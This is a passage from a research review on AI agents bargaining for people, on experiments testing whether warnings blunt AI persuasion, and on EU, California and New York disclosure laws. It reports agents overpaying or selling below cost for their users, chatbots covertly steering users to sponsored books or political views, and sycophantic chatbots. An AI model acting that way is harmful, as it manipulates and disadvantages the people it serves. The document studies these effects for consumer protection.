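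Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Comparing sales of the same item across the runs, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were about 13% and 12% of a typical sale. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

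Participants barely noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic had shown them the results of all four runs before revealing which one counted, so they could compare what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, which could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus. A difference of a couple of dollars on a single item is hard to spot, and people may have cared more about what they got than about what they paid.

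Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to whether items sold, what they sold for or what buyers paid. Items from people who asked for aggressive selling sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices these people had also named.

Anthropic didn't tell participants in Project Deal about the difference between the models until the market was over, so the project does not test forewarning. It shows that people can be at a disadvantage without realising it, which is the problem a warning is supposed to fix. But it suggests that a warning alone would have done little to help them, because they couldn't step in during a negotiation and the most obvious response, telling the agent to be tougher, didn't work. They would have needed the chance to change agents, set stricter price limits or stay out of the market.

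The participants were also volunteers trading unwanted belongings with colleagues. Anthropic warns that the completed deals were not a random sample, so its price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar differences between AI agents bargaining over 50 real products, drawn at random from a set of vehicles, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Stronger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, but the choice of seller affected the discount far more than the choice of buyer. Switching buyers changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the weakest model was selling, while switching sellers changed it by up to 14.9 points when the weakest model was buying.

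One possible reason is that only the seller knew the wholesale cost, so a capable seller had more information to use. If the same holds in real shops, consumers will gain less from paying for a better agent than merchants will. Newer models are far better than the ones Zhu and colleagues tested, so the exact figures are out of date, but an information advantage like the seller's doesn't disappear when both sides upgrade.

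Some of the agents also harmed the people they worked for. Buyers' agents sometimes went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost. Agents with generous budgets settled too early, while those with smaller budgets got larger discounts on the same products. A user who tells an agent the most they can afford may therefore pay more than one who gives it a lower limit.

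In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two agents had to agree on a quantity and a payment for a product, but only the buyer knew how much demand there was for it. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but with the weakest class of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest.

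The agents' instructions included the formulas for calculating their profits, so the weaker agents could have checked a contract before accepting it. They resemble Samuelson and Bazerman's buyers, who also had all the facts they needed. The remedy is simpler for agents, because a company can have ordinary software reject any contract that shows a loss.

More capable models did not always get the larger share of the gains. Replacing an OpenAI buyer with a weaker OpenAI model, against the same OpenAI seller, cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, in line with Project Deal. The pattern did not hold across companies. When selling to other companies' best models, Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains, less than any other seller, while Google's kept 48%. Project Deal couldn't have shown this because both of its models came from Anthropic.

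Instructions also mattered much more in Liang and Xu's study than in Project Deal. How the agents split the gains depended most on how patient they were instructed to be, meaning how much they should mind a delay. This accounted for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. Both agents knew how patient the other was, and an agent that minded delay less had a real bargaining advantage, which an agent does not get from being told to sound aggressive. Liang and Xu also describe a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations in which the wording of the instructions was a central factor. Anthropic acknowledges that its Project Deal result is somewhat in tension with other research on prompting.

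These results would make it hard to write an accurate warning about the other side's agent. A warning that the seller is using a more capable model would be a fair guide to the price when both models come from the same company, but it could mislead a buyer facing Alibaba's best model, which is highly capable but gets poor terms as a seller. A buyer would learn more from the prices the seller's agent recently accepted for the same product.

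## Do labels and warnings protect people who talk with a persuasive AI?

A chatbot talks to people directly, unlike an AI agent that bargains for them out of sight, so a warning can stay on the screen throughout the conversation. Researchers have tested such warnings on opinions, purchases and personal disputes. Most warnings did not clearly change what people thought or chose, even when people believed them. Short warnings about the AI's motives have worked better, at least in political conversations.

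### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in live text conversations about British policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The figures below are relative to participants who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

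| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and still lost.

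The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when the other side was making things up.

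Someone who knows that an AI may mislead them still can't check 37 claims during a short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's long, fast messages may also give people less chance to think of counterarguments.

AI also raised more money. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The effects on opinion mostly faded, however. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

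### Persuasion in everyday use

These experiments paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. 3,160 American voters used a chatbot platform the researchers had built for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

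Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The share in favour of a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by about 21 points after the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy. When it did bring up the subject, it wrote much less about it than the open persuader did. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did see such an argument.

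Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than others to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. But they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have worked as a mild forewarning.

Compared with people who had chatted about autumn, people in the open conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. They still changed their minds by a large amount, though recognising the attempt may have reduced the effect.

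In the study, a permanent banner about persuasion would have been relevant to only about one conversation in thirty, even though the platform was designed to persuade. Bank customers may stop reading warnings that appear even on harmless payments, and chatbot users could stop reading a permanent banner for the same reason. A live alert would avoid this problem if it appeared only when the chatbot began to argue.

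### Telling people that an AI wrote it

The simplest label states that the author is an AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this label on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

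The messages shifted support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the AI label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, it changed the shift by 0.11 points, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed up to about 18% of the effect, but the results are not consistent with it removing half.

Afterwards, 94.6% of people who saw the AI label agreed that an AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. However, the label called the AI an expert, which could have made the message more credible and offset any distrust of machines.

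A simpler explanation is that learning who wrote an argument doesn't show what is wrong with it. A good case for paying student athletes is equally good whether a person or a computer wrote it. But a photograph is evidence of an event only if the event took place, which may be why labels on AI-generated images do reduce belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and people's stated willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

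Labels can also make readers worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China accurate and false posts about health and food, all written by AI. A red label saying that AI wrote the posts made the accurate ones seem less credible and the false ones more credible. The study measured how credible the posts seemed, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

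Results on persuasion are mixed too. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research, describes a study in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. It also describes conversations with a language model that reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and did so more when people thought they were talking to a human. In both cases, distrust of AI made corrections of false beliefs less effective.

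### Choosing a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a warning in an experiment where 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone picking blindly would take a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five AI models.

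The last column below shows how well people spotted the promotion, measured as the share of books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants chose | Took a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
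| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels for the user | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together reduced the share of people taking a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They may have helped, but even with a 12-point fall, people would still take sponsored books more than twice as often as they did with the search page.

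Following the chatbot's advice wasn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average these books were no worse than the others. A reader who likes the sound of a novel has little reason to reject it just because it is sponsored. When offered $1 in place of their book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else.

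After the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including among people who had already seen the warning and labels. Some of these people had evidently not connected the labels with the quality of the advice. Salvi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the low detection scores, but they didn't test it.

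The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid the promotion, and covert persuasion was also less effective in the basic income experiment. But users of the chatbot that hid the promotion were still nearly twice as likely to take a sponsored book as users of the search page, and only 14.6% of them reported any bias.

### Naming the tactic

Other warnings describe the method of persuasion. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people real political adverts from Facebook, some of which matched their personality. Half of the matching adverts carried a pop-up warning that the style seemed tailored to appeal to them. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, participants rated the matching adverts more persuasive than the others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. Each study had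 at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% reduction.

Adverts can't respond to objections, and people's ratings of an advert don't show whether it changed their opinions. The pop-up also gave people no reason to doubt any particular claim, since an advert in a style they enjoy may still be accurate.

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong, is a more personal tactic. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The longest also mentioned harm to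 relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
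| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Their data support a weaker conclusion. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by nearly as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity, although only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to count a benefit as absent only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The data didn't rule this out for people's belief that they were right, where improvements of up to 0.19 or 0.20 remain plausible. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for willingness to repair the relationship, where the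 data did rule out an improvement that large from the longer warning.

All the participants talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them or what share of that influence a warning removed. Any protection was probably small.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood. The warnings didn't reduce that feeling, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. They also suggest, without testing either idea, that people may think the warning applies to others, or may feel that they now understand the system and so rely on it more.

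### Knowing that a video is fake

Deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) are a strict test of whether knowing that something is fake removes its influence, because people who know that a filmed confession is fake have no reason to rely on it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit taking a bribe.

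The second experiment compared a general warning that deepfakes exist with a specific warning that this video was fake. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor instead of the deepfake, and some of them got the same warnings. The table shows the share who judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
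| Fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

When background noise hid the confession, 10.4% of people judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. Compared with that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the fake video's effect. The general warning also reduced the number of people who thought Carter was guilty, but it didn't make them more likely to think the video was fake. It lowered guilt ratings among people who watched the real video too. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which may teach people to distrust genuine evidence.

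In each experiment, between 45% and 54% of those who had seen a warning and believed the video was a deepfake still judged the person guilty because of it. They had noticed and believed the warning, so the failure came at a later step.

The result may exaggerate the problem, because Carter was a character in an invented story. Participants could reasonably have treated the video as a clue to the plot, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their framing of the task might explain part of the video's influence. The second experiment also had only 34 to 40 people watching the fake video under each kind of warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a further test, in which a fake witness accuses someone else of a crime. Giving viewers other reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning work better.

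### A warning that cut persuasion by about half

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a much better result from a few sentences shown before a conversation. Participants read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present only one side of an issue, and can have motives beyond giving accurate information. They also read that people can prompt the models "to persuade or manipulate".

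In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI was told to argue for.

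The warning reduced the shift in opinion by 1.81 points out of 100 in the first experiment. In the second, the general warning reduced it by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance, and the warning that also named the AI's side reduced it by 3.50 points. The two versions did not differ significantly, possibly because people can work out which side an AI is on from its first reply.

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%, with a plausible range from 36.8% to 59.5%. The reduction did not vary significantly between topics or experiments. The estimate includes every study their team had run on such warnings, so it does not omit unsuccessful ones.

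General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and a true fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. People apparently became more resistant to persuasion in this conversation without losing much trust in AI in general.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the narrow range makes it look. Warnings reduced the shift in opinion by an average of 2.06 points, and opinions in the unwarned groups shifted by an average of 8.42 points. Dividing the first by the second gives a reduction of about a quarter. This doesn't refute the 48%, because the two averages weight the topics and experiments differently and the 8.42 is very imprecise, but the "half" depends partly on how the researchers combined the results.

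The warning may also have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages indicate. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody argues with them. Since the AI usually argued against people's starting views, some of the shift in both groups may have come from this tendency rather than from persuasion.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports the main finding with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In July 2026, people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular position, using a persuasion prompt from earlier work by Hackenburg. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it, while another group was told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and disclosing its intent reduced persuasion.

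### Resisting good advice

A warning about motives can also make people resist an AI that is telling the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told ChatGPT to be persuasive but truthful and had it try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

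Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. After that warning, 22.1% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 34.4% without a warning.

The transcripts provide some of the best evidence on how a motive warning works. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, rather than simply dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. Older forewarning research would predict this, but here the extra effort helped people hold on to a mistake.

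Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, this one slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots (by 0.10 standard deviations). Perhaps accusing one chatbot of party bias makes people distrust others more than a general explanation does, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

Neither experiment required participants to tell an honest chatbot from a manipulative one. Orchinik and Rand's warning may therefore have improved discernment, or it may have made people harder to persuade of anything. Participants' trust in AI stayed stable, which is consistent with improved discernment, but this is weak evidence because someone can trust AI in general and still resist persuasion in an argument. A good test would be to give people the same warning and then have them talk to either a balanced chatbot or a misleading one.

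### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments on text. "Identity" means that the warning stated that an AI was involved.

| Study | What the warning disclosed | AI model | Outcome | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Identity | GPT-4o | Policy opinion | Not significant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Identity | GPT-4o | Belief in being right | Not significant |
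| Ibrahim and colleagues | Tactic (flattery) | GPT-4o | Belief in being right | Not significant |
| Carrella and colleagues | Tactic (personal targeting) | None, existing adverts | Rated persuasiveness | No meaningful change |
| Salvi and colleagues | Motive (sponsorship) | Five models | Choice of book | 5.7 points lower, not significant |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Motive (party bias) | GPT-4.1 | Economic belief | 28% less persuasion |
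| Orchinik and Rand | Possible motive and selective evidence | GPT-4.1, Grok 4.5 | Political opinion | 48% less persuasion |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Motive (intent to persuade) | GPT-5.6 Terra | Opinion on an issue | Less persuasion |

Motive warnings look more useful than labels about identity or tactics. This makes sense, because a motive gives people a reason to expect selective evidence, while an AI author could be fair. But Orchinik and Rand's warning also described a tactic, the one-sided use of evidence, and nobody has tested its sentences separately. The sponsorship warning also disclosed a motive, but it had no significant effect.

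The outcome studied may matter as much as the warning's wording. Every clear success involved opinions or beliefs about public issues. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the AI usually argued against something the person already thought, so people who were warned had a position to defend. A shopper who wants a good novel has no position to defend, and someone in a dispute with a friend may be glad to hear that they were right. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has used the same warning for a political argument, a purchase and a personal dispute.

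Gallegos and colleagues' result is hard to interpret for the same reason. They chose policies on which people had weak opinions, so their participants may have had little to defend, whatever the label disclosed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* avoids this problem by testing an identity label and a disclosure of intent with the same chatbot.

The choice of model doesn't explain the pattern well. Two of the experiments where warnings worked used GPT-4.1, but warnings also worked with Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The sponsorship experiment found no significant differences between its five models. But comparisons between experiments can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of its instructions, the topic or the year.

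Timing can't explain it either, because people saw nearly all of these warnings immediately before or during the persuasion and answered questions soon afterwards. The experiments therefore don't show whether a warning still works a week after someone reads it, or whether warned people remain less persuaded months later, when most of the AI's effect on unwarned people has faded too.

Only some of the proposed explanations have direct support. Limiting how much and how fast an AI writes makes it less persuasive. A warning about party bias makes people argue more, although the experiment doesn't prove that the arguing caused the resistance. People who saw Gallegos and colleagues' AI label mostly believed it, so disbelief can't explain why it failed. Two other explanations are still guesses: that flattery works by making people feel understood, and that shoppers don't connect a sponsorship label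 with biased advice.

### If the AI becomes more persuasive

A warning that works well today may leave people less protected against a better persuader. Suppose an AI shifts opinions by 10 points and a warning halves the effect to 5. If a new model shifts opinions by 20 points and the warning still halves the effect, people who are warned will shift by 10 points, as much as people without a warning did with the old model.

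| | Current model | Model twice as persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 10 points | 20 points |
| With a warning | 5 points | 10 points |

People who read the warning and talk to the new model shift by 10 points, as much as unwarned people did with the old one. The improvement has cancelled the warning's benefit, although warned people still shift less than unwarned people who talk to the new model. If a warning removes a share r of an AI's influence, a new model cancels the benefit once it is 1/(1 − r) times as persuasive as the old one. That is about 1.9 times for a 48% reduction and about 1.4 times for the 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

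This is only an illustration. AI may not become twice as persuasive, and the percentage of its persuasive effect that a warning removes may change as models improve. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference in that percentage between their two experiments, which used different models, but two experiments on different topics are too few to establish a rule.

If a warning halved the shift of about 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for current AI systems, about 6.5 points would remain. That is close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved with people who had received no warning.

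## What must AI companies tell users, and can it protect them?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, the kind of label that had the least effect in those experiments. Their rules on sponsorship are patchier. California and New York restrict flattery instead of requiring companies to warn users about it. None of these laws requires a company to tell users how good its system is at persuading or bargaining.

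### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (*Article 50*, European Commission). Users must be told by the first interaction, and Article 50 doesn't require the company to tell them again.

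Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that organisations using AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. They must also tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions.

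These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force from that July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Providers of generators already on the market got until 2 December to start marking their output. This extension never covered chatbot notices or deepfake labels, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

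The Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling AI content in June 2026. It is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding either.

Article 5, by contrast, bans conduct outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The Act's preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but still can't resist, so a company can't escape the ban just by announcing what it is doing. The fines are also higher, at up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

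But the ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that steers a reader towards a sponsored novel would almost certainly not meet these conditions. The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

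### California and New York

The two states began with companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Operators must always give this notice to users they know to be minors, and must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

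New York requires operators of AI companions to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would be misled. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and *Section 1703* (New York State Senate, 2025) sets out the penalties.

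California has since passed a stricter law for children, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The law's text, in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires operators to label advertisements shown to children and to remind children periodically that they are talking to an AI. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, claiming to be human or conscious, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Operators that don't determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone.

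| Law | What the company must disclose | When | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That it is an AI, unless obvious | By the first interaction | Anyone dealing with the system | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That a deepfake or unreviewed public-interest text is AI-made | By the first exposure | The audience | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
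| California, SB 243 | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person would be misled | Not specified | All users | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if higher |
| California, SB 243 | That it is an AI, with a reminder to take a break | At least every three hours | Known minors | Same |
| California, SB 243 | That companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Not specified | All users | Same |
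| California, SB 1119 | That it is an AI, and which content is advertising | Periodically, and with each advertisement | Children, from 1 July 2027 | $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional |
| New York, Section 1702 | That the user is not talking to a human | At the start (at most once a day), then every three hours | All users of AI companions | $15,000 per day |

California's SB 1119 deletes the special duties towards minors in the state's earlier law. Nothing in its text delays the deletion, so on the state's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties start. Unless another law fills the gap, a child who uses a companion chatbot in California during those six months will be entitled only to the notices that adults get.

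New York's newest law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), bans operators from offering minors twelve kinds of feature, including flattery or sycophancy, personal opinions, and any suggestion that the system is human or feels emotions. Operators must check that users are not minors before offering them these features. The law was signed in October and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers most general chatbots as well as companions, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

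Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that states are moving beyond basic disclosures to regulating how chatbots are designed (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). She also warned that some of the banned categories are broadly worded or undefined. The New York law doesn't define flattery, for example, so a chatbot that praises a good essay might break it.

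California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots that only handle customer service, and New York's ban exempts them if they can't discuss anything else. So the companion laws leave out many chatbots that sell things. An older California law, in force since 2019, partly fills this gap by forbidding the use of a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

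### Identity, interest, risk and capability

Nearly all the duties in the table are about telling users that they are dealing with an AI. In the experiments on policy messages and personal disputes, telling people this had no detectable effect on what they came to believe. The legal notices may do even less in a short conversation, because a sales pitch or a political argument can end long before a three-hour reminder appears.

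An identity notice could matter more to someone who thinks they are talking to a person. A lonely man sending gifts to a chatbot girlfriend he believes is human would learn from the notice that she isn't, and that fact affects what his gifts can achieve. The label experiments didn't test this kind of case, and the operator in such a case may be a criminal who ignores the law.

An interest disclosure tells the user who gains if they follow the advice. EU consumer law requires traders to clearly disclose paid placements in search results, but it is less clear how that rule applies to a recommendation made during a conversation. In the United States, FTC staff wrote in non-binding guidance in 2023 that people should know when a chatbot steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

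SB 1119 is similarly unclear. Operators must label all advertising they display to a child. They must also stop the chatbot from inserting advertising, except in recommendations the user explicitly asks for. If a child asks for a good book and gets a sponsored one, that exception applies, but whether the operator must still label it depends on whether a paid answer counts as advertising "displayed" to the child.

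The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may eventually add to these rules. The Commission has consulted on rules against dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. Companies will have no duties under it until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

The evidence for interest disclosures is limited, and the warning and labels in the sponsored-book experiment had no statistically significant effect.

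Article 50 requires a chatbot notice only when an AI system interacts directly with a person. Read literally, it doesn't help a shopper whose AI agent is buying for them and bargaining with the seller's agent, because the shopper talks only to their own agent. The shopper might want to know whether their agent's developer earns a commission from certain sellers, but neither Article 50 nor the companion laws require the developer to disclose it.

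The clearest risk disclosure in these laws is California's statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. It doesn't specify the harm, which minors are at risk, or what they should do about it. It includes almost nothing that Mileti and Peek's standards for disaster warnings call for. The label experiments didn't test this wording, and much more specific warnings about flattery had no clear effect on people's belief that they were in the right.

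Orchinik and Rand's warning, the most successful in the research on AI persuasion, was also partly a risk disclosure. None of these laws requires anything like it. A legislature could copy its few sentences but would have to decide when they should appear. In the experiments, participants saw them immediately before a conversation in which the AI was certain to argue for something, which isn't the case in most everyday conversations with a chatbot.

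**Capability.** A capability disclosure would tell users how well the system performs against people like them. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations, but the documents go to businesses that build on the models. Once the postponed rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to give similar instructions to the organisations that use those systems. New York has also passed a law under which large developers of the most advanced models must publish certain documents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish them and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. A determined user could look these documents up, but nobody has to show them to someone about to bargain with the system.

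No experiment on AI labels has measured what a capability disclosure would do. Older research on forewarning suggests that a disclosure could backfire by making people agree in advance. Companies would also find it hard to give an honest number for how persuasive AI is. AI persuaded people strongly in single conversations but barely moved them over eight weeks of everyday use, and a user who saw only one of these results would be misled.

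### What a label can do without protecting anyone

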